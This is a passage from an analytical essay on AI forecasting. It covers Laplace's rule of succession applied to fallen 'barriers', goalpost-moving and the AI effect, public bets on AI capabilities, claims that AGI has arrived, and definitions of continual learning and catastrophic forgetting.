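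| Barrier | Who named it, and when | What changed | Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Levesque and colleagues, 2012; Marcus, 2020 | Models learned everyday knowledge from text | Mostly scaling, plus further training | Largely fallen; some inconsistency, weaker with images |
| Few-shot learning | Lake and colleagues, 2016 | Models learned from examples in the prompt | Scaling alone | Fallen, within a session |
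| Multi-step reasoning | Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988; Kambhampati's group, 2022 | Models wrote out their working and learned to do it well | Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | Fallen |
| Confident guessing | Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Some models now usually admit ignorance | Varies by developer; more knowledge is not enough | Partly open; rates from 4% to 59% |
| Adversarial inputs | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Attacks became harder | Training on attacks; outside filters | Open |
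| Sample efficiency | Lake and colleagues, 2016 | Models learn faster within a session | More training data, as a way around the problem | Partly open |
| Catastrophic forgetting | McCloskey and Cohen, 1989 | Developers freeze the weights | Avoidance | Open |

Lake and colleagues appear twice in the list because their broad 2016 complaint, that networks needed too much data, is counted as one fallen barrier and one that is partly open. GPT-3 could learn from a prompt with little data, but it still needed a lot of data in training. Someone else could reasonably divide the list differently and get a different count.

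### Turning the list into a probability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of another success from a record of successes and failures. If *s* of *n* past cases succeeded, the chance that the next one will is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the rule follows from two assumptions. The first is that the cases are independent and share the same unknown chance of success. The second is that, before any case is seen, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of successes doesn't produce certainty.

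Under Laplace's rule of succession, three falls in three cases give the next barrier a 4/5, or 80 percent, chance of falling. Adding guessing, adversarial inputs and sample efficiency as barriers that have not fallen makes it three falls in six cases, which lowers the chance to 4/8, or 50 percent. The count leaves out catastrophic forgetting because it is a large part of the continual learning problem, and the question is whether that problem will be solved.

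The result also depends on what counts as a success.

| What counts as a success | Record | Estimate for the next barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier fell, by any remedy | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| The same, with the three added barriers | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| The same, counting guessing as fallen because one model rarely does it | 4 of 6 | 63% |
| The barrier fell to scaling alone | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| The same, with the three added barriers | 1 of 6 | 25% |

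The last two rows include only few-shot learning, though one could argue for adding common sense. These are the rows that matter for the claim that continual learning needs a new idea.

With so few cases, the starting assumptions matter as much as the record. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane allowed for the possibility that a generalization holds without exception. If one gives even odds beforehand to "every barrier of this kind falls", three falls in three cases raise its probability to 80 percent. In the remaining 20 percent, where the generalization is false, Laplace's rule still gives the next barrier an 80 percent chance of falling, which adds 16 points. The next barrier's total chance of falling is therefore 96 percent. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives Haldane's figure as Laplace's multiplied by (*n* + 3)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of cases so far, all of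 them falls.

A more sceptical starting point lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success before any evidence, which Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, considered implausibly high for forecasting AGI. Starting instead with one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures makes the initial chance 10 percent, and the same three fallen barriers raise it to 4/13, or 31 percent. Depending on the starting point, three successes in three cases can therefore give anything from 31 to 96 percent, even if everyone agrees on which cases to include.

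Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He took the earth to be about 5,000 years old and calculated odds of more than 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule assumes we have no reason to favour any particular frequency beforehand, which is no longer true once we know how the sun works. Researchers also know something about how language models learn and why they forget. That knowledge should count for more than a list of six fallen barriers, whether or not it suggests that scaling will solve continual learning.

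### Which cases people remember

Amodei and Kokotajlo recalled their examples after the barriers had fallen. A confident "never" followed by a working product makes a better story than a problem that has barely changed in a year, so people are more likely to remember it. Suppose critics named 20 barriers and ten fell. If people remember eight of the ten that fell but only two of the ten that didn't, 80% of the barriers on their list will have fallen, although the true share is 50%. These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed full list of barriers from which to calculate the real ones.

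Alexander's 2022 retest of GPT-3's failures had a similar flaw. Critics' lists of what AI still can't do are selective too. They include only barriers that haven't fallen, so they can't show how often barriers fall.

It is also a mistake to assume that an open barrier will stay open. At the end of 2018, someone who applied Laplace's rule to common sense, few-shot learning and multi-step reasoning would have counted no falls in three cases and given the next barrier a 20 percent chance of falling. All three have since fallen, so the same calculation now gives 80 percent. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, so they record how long each patient has survived so far. By the end of 2026, guessing had been open for about six years, sample efficiency for ten, adversarial inputs for 13 and catastrophic forgetting for 37. The 50 percent estimate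 counts every open barrier as a failure, however recently someone named it.

### Why three falls may be less than three pieces of evidence

Laplace's rule assumes independent cases, which these clearly are not. GPT-3 was a landmark for both common sense and few-shot learning. Reasoning models started from the same kind of pretrained transformer, and all three barriers fell while developers were rapidly increasing computing power. If large-scale pretraining was the main cause each time, the record is closer to one success than to three, and after one success in one case the rule gives the next barrier only a 67 percent chance of falling.

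A shared cause can also help the optimists. If continual learning depends on the same things as the earlier abilities, their success is more relevant to it than three unrelated successes would be. But if pretraining does little for lasting memory, their success is nearly irrelevant, and counting fallen barriers doesn't show which is true.

### When a new paradigm might come

None of these percentages includes a date. If each barrier is a case, one that falls in 2027 and one that falls in 2060 both count as successes. A forecaster could treat each year as a case instead, but then the choice of unit affects the answer. Before any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year if each year is a case. If each month is a case, the chance of at least one success in that year is 92 percent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*,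 proposed a correction for problems with applying the rule to events over time.

A different rule deals with waiting directly. Suppose people have awaited something for *t* years, and nothing suggests that today is near the beginning or the end of the wait. Then the fraction of the wait already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The thing arrives within *s* more years only if the whole wait lasts at most *t* + *s* years, which means that the fraction already over is at least *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of that is

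1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*) = *s*/(*t* + *s*)

The chance reaches 50 percent after another *t* years and 25 percent after a third of that time.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, posted in May 2026, Scott Alexander used this reasoning, which he calls Lindy's Law, against people who dismiss the risk of AGI because they think it needs a new paradigm. He assumed for the sake of argument that it does, and asked how long one would take. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. He dated modern deep learning to 2010, making it 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an advance as important as that one within about five years. Optimists who think language models are enough expect AGI on much the same schedule, so he concluded that needing a new paradigm is no reason to think AGI is far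 off.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a problem needing a new idea won't be solved for decades. It is weaker as a forecast for continual learning, because Alexander measures the wait for any advance as important as the transformer, and the next one might not address continual learning. To estimate the wait for a solution to this particular problem, it is at least as natural to count from 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting.

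| Start of the clock | Years waited by 2026 | Years until the chance is 25% | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, catastrophic forgetting described | 37 | about 12 | 8% |
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | about 5 | 16% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 2020, GPT-3 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 | under 1 | 60% |

The optimists' best reply is that we should count how long forgetting has gone unsolved only from the start of large-scale training, around 2020. The networks of 1989 were tiny, and nobody had a capable pretrained model that only needed to stop forgetting to learn on the job. On this view, three decades of failure with small networks are weak evidence about large ones.

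The past barriers give this reply some support. Counting from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper, someone in 2017 would have given multi-step reasoning a 19 percent chance of falling by 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared. Counting from 1984, when Lenat began the Cyc project, they would have given common sense a 15 percent chance of falling by 2023. Both barriers fell by those dates, so counting from the early starting points was too pessimistic both times. But people remember these barriers because they fell, and adversarial robustness is still unsolved after the same years of large-scale training.

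The number of researchers matters too. Suppose the rule applies to the total research effort so far instead of years, and that this total doubles every three years. The chance then reaches 25 percent when the total has grown by a third, which takes about 15 months, and 50 percent after three years. The starting date hardly matters, because most of the work is recent. Alexander doesn't go this far, because he thinks new ideas get harder to find and a growing field usually just offsets this, keeping the time between advances roughly constant. But he expects AI to advance faster, because its research workforce has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will increasingly contribute.

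He also doubts that a new paradigm would take long to put to use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. He thinks that if scaling stopped working, the leading laboratories could try the alternatives they already knew about within a few months. That seems optimistic for continual learning, since Patel, Karpathy and Sutskever had all pointed out the gap by 2025 and researchers have had strong reasons to look for a solution.

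### The reference class problem

The choice of clock is part of a wider problem, which is that continual learning belongs to many reference classes. These include things experts said neural networks couldn't do, weaknesses of neural networks known since the 1980s, and technologies that enthusiasts expected within a few years. Barriers in the first class have often fallen, but the other two classes look much less encouraging.

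A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked believers in AGI to examine the many failed predictions that some technology would arrive by a given year, and to explain why they couldn't have the same blind spots. Another reader replied that AI differs from technologies like nuclear fusion because its progress is easy to see, from simple chatbots to agents that carry out long tasks. That distinction is fair for AI in general, but it applies to continual learning only if that ability has been improving too.

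Critics also object that there is no special reason to use "surprises so far" as the reference class for forecasts. Language models have done things that many experts didn't expect, but this doesn't favor any specific forecast, such as AGI by 2029. If all abilities are lumped together, search engines also look like an enormous step towards intelligence, because they suddenly let a computer that couldn't write a poem display one. Optimists answer that anyone who thinks the next barrier is different should say how to measure the difference and show that models are making no progress on it. They add that even a flat trend can mislead, since scores on ARC-AGI hardly moved for years until reasoning models arrived.

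### Counting abilities against computing power

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, draws a more pessimistic lesson from much the same history. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, his colleague Matthew Barnett described how an optimist might reason. In this account, game-playing fell in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such domains are left, they might all fall within 10 to 15 years.

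Erdil objected that computing power had grown extremely fast over that period and could not keep growing that fast past the end of the decade. When Barnett asked how much growth it had taken for the three barriers to fall, he answered, "Nine orders of magnitude", a billionfold increase. Barnett agreed that this was a very good point.

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the start-up Mechanize with Erdil, said in an interview with Patel the same year that AI had gained about one big new ability for every three orders of magnitude of computing power. He thought computing power might grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of the world's output. He suggested that models might still need coherence over very long tasks, agency, and full understanding of images and sound as well as text. At the old rate, the remaining growth would produce only one of these.

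If new abilities arrive at random at Besiroglu's rate and 3.5 orders of magnitude remain, the chance of at least one more is about 69 percent, but the chance of three or more is only about 11 percent. Someone who accepts this induction can therefore expect another barrier to fall soon and still doubt that it will be continual learning. Erdil similarly expected one more barrier comparable to mathematics to fall before 2030, but guessed that it would be something other than agency, perhaps performance on very long texts.

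Patel replied that the last few steps had needed little extra computing power. Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot took about 1 percent more, and reinforcement learning for reasoning was also a small fraction of the total at the time. He asked why agency should be different. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy to add only because developers already have the groundwork. In 2015 they would first have needed thousands of chips, trillions of words of data and years of engineering.

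Besiroglu is right about 2015, but his answer weakens the induction. If most of the billionfold increase in compute went into a foundation that every later ability can use, dividing the increase evenly among three abilities overstates how much compute the next one needs. The count of three is also debatable. Counting few-shot learning separately from other language abilities makes it four, or one for every 2.25 orders of magnitude. Erdil's list is also at least as selective as Amodei's.

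Evidence since then counts against the slow rate. Erdil said in 2025 that if models suddenly became competent at games they had never seen, it would change his mind more than the growth of AI companies' revenue had. About a year and a half later, GPT-6 Astra made progress of that kind on ARC-AGI-3, although the test's environments are much simpler than most commercial games. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, as Patel estimated in 2025, it had increased about eightfold by then, which is less than one order of magnitude. Erdil had already admitted to being too pessimistic about mathematics and revenue, and had shortened his forecast for AI that can do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

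His strongest point, which doesn't depend on the rate, is that people who think only one or two abilities are missing have a poor track record, because someone could have said the same in 2010. This is also an induction from past experience, and it counts against anyone who treats continual learning as the last obstacle to AGI, whether or not they expect it to fall.

### Evidence about the sceptics

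The record may be better evidence about expert warnings than about barriers. Suppose researchers say that a new idea is necessary in 90 percent of the cases where it is, but also in 60 percent of the cases where it isn't. Someone who hears such a warning, and had thought it 50 percent likely that a new idea was necessary, should raise that estimate only to 60 percent. These rates are made up, but the history of neural networks suggests that false alarms are common.

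An optimist can make this argument without showing that continual learning resembles common sense or reasoning. It is a good reason not to defer to Sutton or Karpathy just because they are eminent, but it has no bearing on the specific reasons they give, such as a deployed model's weights never changing.

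## Goalpost-moving and the AI effect

Critics who see one barrier fall often name another. Optimists call this goalpost-moving, which means replacing a test with a harder one after a machine has passed it, without admitting that the machine passed. The AI effect is the related tendency to stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it.

Accusing someone of moving the goalposts requires showing that they made an earlier claim and have since changed their standard. The AI effect is a change in how people in general use the word "intelligence", and it can happen without any individual changing their standard. For example, someone who first thought about chess after computers had mastered it may think that playing it takes no intelligence, without ever having believed otherwise.

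### Where the idea of the AI effect comes from

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever someone got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple, informal problems, a "chorus of critics" would say, "That's not thinking" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect*, 2016). She also noticed that other fields absorb AI's practical successes, which leaves AI researchers with the unsolved problems.

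The best-known version is Tesler's Theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which is close to the wording in Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. But Tesler wrote in his CV that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970. He was recalling a remark from decades earlier, so the exact words are hard to check.

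The popular wording is a joke about a research field, and it is nearly true by definition because researchers work on unsolved problems. Tesler's original is a criticism of how people think about themselves. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence. By that definition, no machine could be intelligent, whatever it did.

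### Chess

Chess is the usual example of the AI effect. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), the computer chess pioneer recalls that people thought chess was the game in which the human intellect "was put to the real test". Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

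On May 11, 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Hoekenga revisited the match ten years later in *Mind over Machine*. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or anything else, and Time's *How Hard Is Chess* argued that it had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. A person needs a mind to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, we conclude only that arithmetic can be done without one. The article drew the same conclusion about chess from Deep Blue's win.

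The argument that a machine's success shows the task didn't need a mind is fairly good for Deep Blue, which won by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else. But the same argument can be made about any ability. If it always holds, no success can ever be evidence of a mind, and anyone who makes it should say what other evidence would count.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* describes two other positions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus maintained as late as 1992 that formidable chess computers would remain science fiction, which was wrong. Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher, pointed out that chess can in theory be reduced to a series of mathematical operations, and argued that the true test of intelligence was creativity, such as the ability to write fiction.

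### Telling a revision from an evasion

Bringsjord's proposal might be a sensible correction or an excuse. Four questions help to tell which, in his case or anyone's:

1. Did the critic call the old test sufficient for intelligence, or only necessary? A learner driver has to pass a written exam, but an examiner who then asks for a road test hasn't moved the goalposts, because nobody said the written exam was enough.
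2. Does the critic admit that the machine passed?
3. Did the critic state the new test before anyone knew how machines would do on it?
4. Has the critic's forecast changed? Someone who expected an ability to take 50 years and saw it arrive in five has learned something about the speed of progress, even if the ability mattered less than expected.

Bringsjord does well on the third question because computers at the time could not write good fiction. Models now write fluent stories on request, so anyone who adopted his test has to accept the result or explain what the stories lack.

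Ernest Davis, who later helped design the Winograd schemas, is a more complicated case. After Kasparov won a first match against Deep Blue in 1996, Davis admitted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's chess prediction. A program built on narrow principles could already beat almost anyone, though it couldn't answer a simple question such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But Davis thought Hofstadter was right "in a deeper sense", because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak.

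Davis clearly admits the failure. He is less convincing when he adds that his deeper point would still hold even if the next program won, as Deep Blue did a year later. If Kasparov's victory was evidence for the importance of abstraction, his defeat should have been at least some evidence against it.

François Chollet responded better when OpenAI's o3 scored well on his ARC-AGI puzzles. He publicly acknowledged the result, and ARC Prize released a harder set while models were still scoring close to zero on it.

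### Patel's defence and the second induction

Patel is an obvious target for the accusation of moving goalposts, since he made continual learning famous just as reasoning models were becoming prominent. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called such complaints "often fair" but argued that "some amount of goal post shifting is justified". He wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work.

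By his account, researchers had since solved general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning, which people had thought were the obstacles to AGI. Yet AI still did not meet the essay's definition of AGI, which is the ability to fully automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He concluded that intelligence and work involved more than he had realised, and that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow.

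He expects to go through this again. He predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but won't have automated all knowledge work. He expects to say then that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z".

This is a second induction from the same record that the optimists use:

1. People named the abilities that seemed to stand between AI and AGI.
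2. AI gained several of them.
3. AGI did not follow.
4. So when AI gains continual learning, AGI probably won't follow immediately either.

Patel's revision is mostly honest. He admits that he was wrong to treat the old abilities as sufficient. He also committed to a new standard, the share of jobs automated, while AI was far from meeting it. But "X, Y, and Z" are placeholders, so no result could show that he had named the wrong things.

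His other yardstick, trillions of dollars in revenue, measures how widely people use AI as well as what it can do. Amodei told him in February 2026 that even a very useful product must pass a large company's legal and security checks, and that managers must then plan how thousands of employees will use it. Trillions in revenue might therefore come a year or two after the technology, or conceivably five. Patel thinks people use slow adoption to excuse models that aren't good enough. He argues that an AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and that companies hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky. Low revenue in 2028 would not show which of them is right.

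Patel's forecast barely moved during 2025. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person. In December he expected a company to release something it called continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning taking another five to ten years. The record shows that barriers fall quickly, which supports an earlier forecast, but also that overcoming each one is worth less than it seemed, which supports a later one. Patel appears to think these roughly cancel, since he wrote that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict and more useful at the rate sceptics predict.

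### Amodei's answer

When Patel put the second induction to Amodei in February 2026, he used an example from their previous interview. In 2023 Amodei had predicted that in about three years it would be hard to tell a model from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but he felt "unsatisfied" because he had assumed such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work.

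Amodei's reply that supposed barriers tend to dissolve supports the first induction but doesn't answer the second, which already assumes that barriers fall.

His example of software engineering is a better answer. He thought that in a year or two models might do the whole job, including setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem. A single ability can turn out to be only part of what a job needs, but a model that does everything an engineer does can do the job. Patel called this "AGI-complete", meaning about as hard as building AGI. The two men therefore agree fairly closely on what would count as success in software, but disagree about how soon to expect it.

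### How both inductions can hold

The optimists' induction is about whether the next barrier will fall, and Patel's is about whether it will be the last. The two are compatible, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. Because all three earlier barriers fell, the rule gives continual learning an 80 percent chance of falling too. None of those falls brought AGI by Patel's definition, so the rule gives only a 20 percent chance that the next one will. If the two questions are independent, the chance that continual learning falls and AGI follows directly is 16 percent. These figures are fragile because they rest on only three cases.

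People can also raise new barriers in good faith, because they notice a limitation when it becomes the one holding them back. Nobody complained that GPT-2 couldn't learn a podcaster's taste over six months, because it could barely write a coherent page.

If AGI ever arrives, the second induction will have worked for every barrier except the last, and will then fail without warning. It also doesn't show how many barriers remain or how long they will take to overcome. Three more barriers at three years each would take nine years if researchers worked on them one after another, but might take only three if they worked on all of them at once.

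It also doesn't follow that AI short of AGI is unimportant. A passage in *Douglas Hofstadter*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents Hofstadter's failed chess prediction as a reason for alarm. It describes people being surprised "again and again" by how much AI can do without being generally intelligent, and expresses concern that such systems will become very capable while remaining unpredictable.

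### Bets with the terms fixed in advance

A bet makes it harder to move the goalposts, because both sides write down the test before they know the result. Scott Alexander made one in June 2022 with Vitor, a reader of his blog who thought image generators would need something close to general intelligence to get complicated scenes right. Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet around the same time, and at the end of 2024 he agreed on one with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

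| Bet | What AI has to do | Stakes | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | By June 2025, draw at least three of five scenes correctly in every detail, with ten tries at each | $100 | Alexander declared victory in July 2025 |
| Marcus's offer to Musk, 2022 | By 2029, do at least three of five tasks | $100,000 | Musk never accepted |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | By the end of 2027, do at least eight of ten tasks | $2,000 from Marcus or $20,000 from Brundage, to charity | Open |

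Alexander's scenes included a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Models of the time usually produced most of the right objects but put them in the wrong places. He first declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not draw people, so he accepted robots instead. Readers objected, and the bet stayed open until OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the scenes as specified. In this case the optimist relaxed the test first, and the written terms made that easy to see.

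Alexander's win is good evidence about timing but weak evidence about scaling, because the terms allowed any image model and OpenAI had changed its method. DALL-E 2, its image generator at the time of the bet, started from random noise and gradually turned it into a picture, whereas GPT-4o generated images piece by piece within the language model. A bet on whether scaling is enough would also have to specify which methods count.

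Brundage stands to lose ten times as much as Marcus, so the bet is a good one for him only if he is at least 91 percent sure of winning. The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. They also include writing Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human help. A panel of judges decides the outcome.

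Progress in 2026 has helped Brundage, but less than one might expect. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like a good enough discovery, but Levent Alpöge guided the search, so the judges could decide that he helped too much. A computer can check the proof, which suggests that AI could soon translate published proofs into a checkable form too. But Marcus wins if AI fails at any three of the ten tasks, and judgments of the books and screenplays depend heavily on taste. If the panel rejects both, AI has to do all of the other eight.

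Marcus's second list is harder than his first. The first, from 2022, asked AI to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and none of its five tasks required prize-winning work. This isn't goalpost-moving by the criteria above, because AI had not passed the first test when he wrote the second, and Musk was by then predicting AI smarter than any single human. It is reasonable to test that prediction by asking for a Nobel-quality discovery, as the second list does.

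### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, professors at the University of California San Diego whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence, and that critics ask more of machines than they would of people.

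The comment uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, reports that the professors say this does not require perfection, mastery of every field, humanlike thinking, or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. In an earlier Turing test run by their colleagues, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

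The professors considered the objection that children learn from far fewer examples than language models need. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who reached it in a year. They also think business leaders demand things like instant learning because these are profitable, although nobody requires them of an intelligent person.

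This is a reasonable reply to a complaint about slow learning, but not to the complaint about continual learning, because the slow chess master can keep improving after the ten years. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, offered a better defence. He compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doubted that someone with such a deficit would cease to be generally intelligent. That seems right, but a person who could form no lasting memories would struggle in most jobs, so the comparison better supports the claim that language models can be generally intelligent than the claim that they meet Patel's definition of AGI.

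Other philosophers in the same discussion were more critical. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone, because a giant table listing a good response to every possible input would behave well without being intelligent. He thought it also matters how a system produces its answers. Elisa Freschi thought the chess example failed to address the fact that a language model has far more data available than an infant. She took this as a sign that a baby recognises patterns while a model relies on the quantity of data.

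Daniel Story found the definition "shifty". The professors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics mention physical skills, the professors reply that it is biased to require what humans have. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that the professors slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Many people in the industry use the second term for a system that can do most jobs, and good conversation and olympiad medals don't show that a system can do this.

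### Holding optimists to the same standard

Optimists can also adjust a test to suit the result. The *Nature* comment set out its levels of evidence after models had passed the first two, so it didn't state those two tests in advance. In its favour, the professors used the standard we apply to other people, whose intelligence we judge by what they say and do. But not all optimists accept the comment's conclusion. The same month, Amodei told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", and said that if his "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, everyone in Washington would know.

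The meaning of "modest tweak" can be broadened in the same way, for instance to include the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. If every method that works is then called a modest tweak, the claim that modest tweaks are enough can never be proved wrong. An optimist could avoid this by saying now which solutions to continual learning would count as new ideas. A learning rule that updates the weights during use without catastrophic forgetting would be a fair candidate, but longer context windows would not.

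Forecasts are easier to check. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He later told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but most people had understood the prediction more broadly. He also called it "a very weak criterion", since a company whose AI writes 90 percent of the code may still need all its engineers.

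A sceptic who called a test weak just after AI had passed it would be accused of moving the goalposts. Amodei's defence is that people misunderstood him, and he named harder tests that AI had not yet passed. He expected AI to write all the code next, then do 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then do all of today's tasks. After that, he expected demand for software engineers to fall by 90 percent.

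The date for Amodei's larger forecast is approaching. Anthropic had predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027, AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and use any computer interface that people use for digital work. In February 2026, Amodei gave about even odds that this would take one to three years, so the later dates in that range fall in 2028 and early 2029. This is a small slip, and he had always said he might be off by a year or two. In mathematics, AI may already have reached his standard. For the rest, he has set a test that will be hard to reinterpret, because he finds it hard to imagine that AI won't be earning trillions of dollars by 2030.

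## What counts as continual learning

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*. The year is nearly over, and whether he was right depends on how continual learning is defined. AI has had it since chatbots began keeping notes on their users by one definition, but no widely used model has it by another.

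### Two senses of the term

In a weak sense, a system learns continually if anything it picks up during use persists and affects its later behavior. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of LessWrong posts, treats this as more or less a yes-or-no question. The change can be in the model's weights, its context window, a stored memory, its tools, or the surrounding program that controls when the model runs and what text it receives. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for AI agents, similarly accepts changes to the weights, to information saved outside them, or both.

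The LessWrong series calls a system an "effective" continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, learns useful things efficiently, and doesn't catastrophically forget what it could already do. A chatbot that remembers only its user's name meets the weak definition but is barely an effective learner. Patel's complaint was about effective learning, since he wanted a model to improve the way his editors had.

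How long an improvement has to last is less obvious. *Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates* counts an improvement only once it is saved somewhere that outlasts the session's context window. The LessWrong series counts learning within a very long context as a weak form of continual learning. The difference hardly matters for a short chat, but it would matter for an agent that kept one session open for a three-month project.

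"Without losing old abilities" also needs some slack. People get rusty at skills they don't use, and a good learner should give up beliefs that are out of date. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as growing competence in a changing world, and distinguishes several kinds of change:

- A new type of task requires a new skill, and the model should keep its old ones.
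- When a single fact changes, such as who runs a company, the model should replace that belief and leave the rest alone. The paper calls a failure to do this "catastrophic memorizing".
- When data drifts slowly, as company accounts do from year to year, the model should keep the patterns that last and ignore one year's quirks.
- An agent's own actions change its surroundings, for instance when it edits a file that it will need later.

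A system could handle one of these well and another badly, or store something without being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes that a model can recite a newly trained fact more easily than reason with it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* therefore tests whether a system can combine new facts with old knowledge, bring up a fact that is only indirectly relevant, and recognise what it doesn't know.

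A reasonable test of Patel's barrier is to have a system work for one client for six months, then give it and a fresh copy new tasks for that client. To pass, the experienced system should outperform the fresh copy by about as much as a person would improve after the same work and feedback, and it should still match the fresh copy on unrelated tasks.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Researchers studied continual learning long before language models. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose character changes over time. A major difficulty is catastrophic forgetting.

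A network with two weights can show how it happens. Suppose the network estimates how many hours a job will take. It adds one weight if the job is a translation and the other if the text is legal. Task A consists of legal translations, which take six hours each. Both weights start at zero and apply to every job in Task A, so training raises them equally, to 3.

Task B consists of ordinary translations, which take one hour. The network's first estimate is three hours, so training lowers the translation weight from 3 to 1. It doesn't change the legal weight, which isn't used for these jobs. The network now estimates ordinary translations correctly, but it estimates four hours for a legal one.

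| Stage | Translation weight | Legal weight | Estimate for legal translation (correct: 6) | Estimate for ordinary translation (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| After task B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Trained on both together | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The network could have done both tasks, since weights of 1 and 5 give the right answer every time. It forgot task A because the tasks share a weight and training on task B did not reward correct answers on task A.

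Researchers have tried three main types of remedy. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which in this case leads to the weights in the last row. Another method penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If the penalty here counts as much as the new error, the translation weight stops at 2, and the network is an hour off on both kinds of job. This illustrates the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which making a system less prone to forgetting also makes it worse at learning. The third type gives each task its own weights, which prevents forgetting but can make the network grow with every task.

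Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which earlier learning makes a network worse at learning new things. A network with this problem could fail as a continual learner even if it remembered everything. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition and reinforcement learning problems. With standard methods, deep networks gradually got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network. One possible cause is that some units end up outputting zero for every input, so training gets no signal about how to adjust them.

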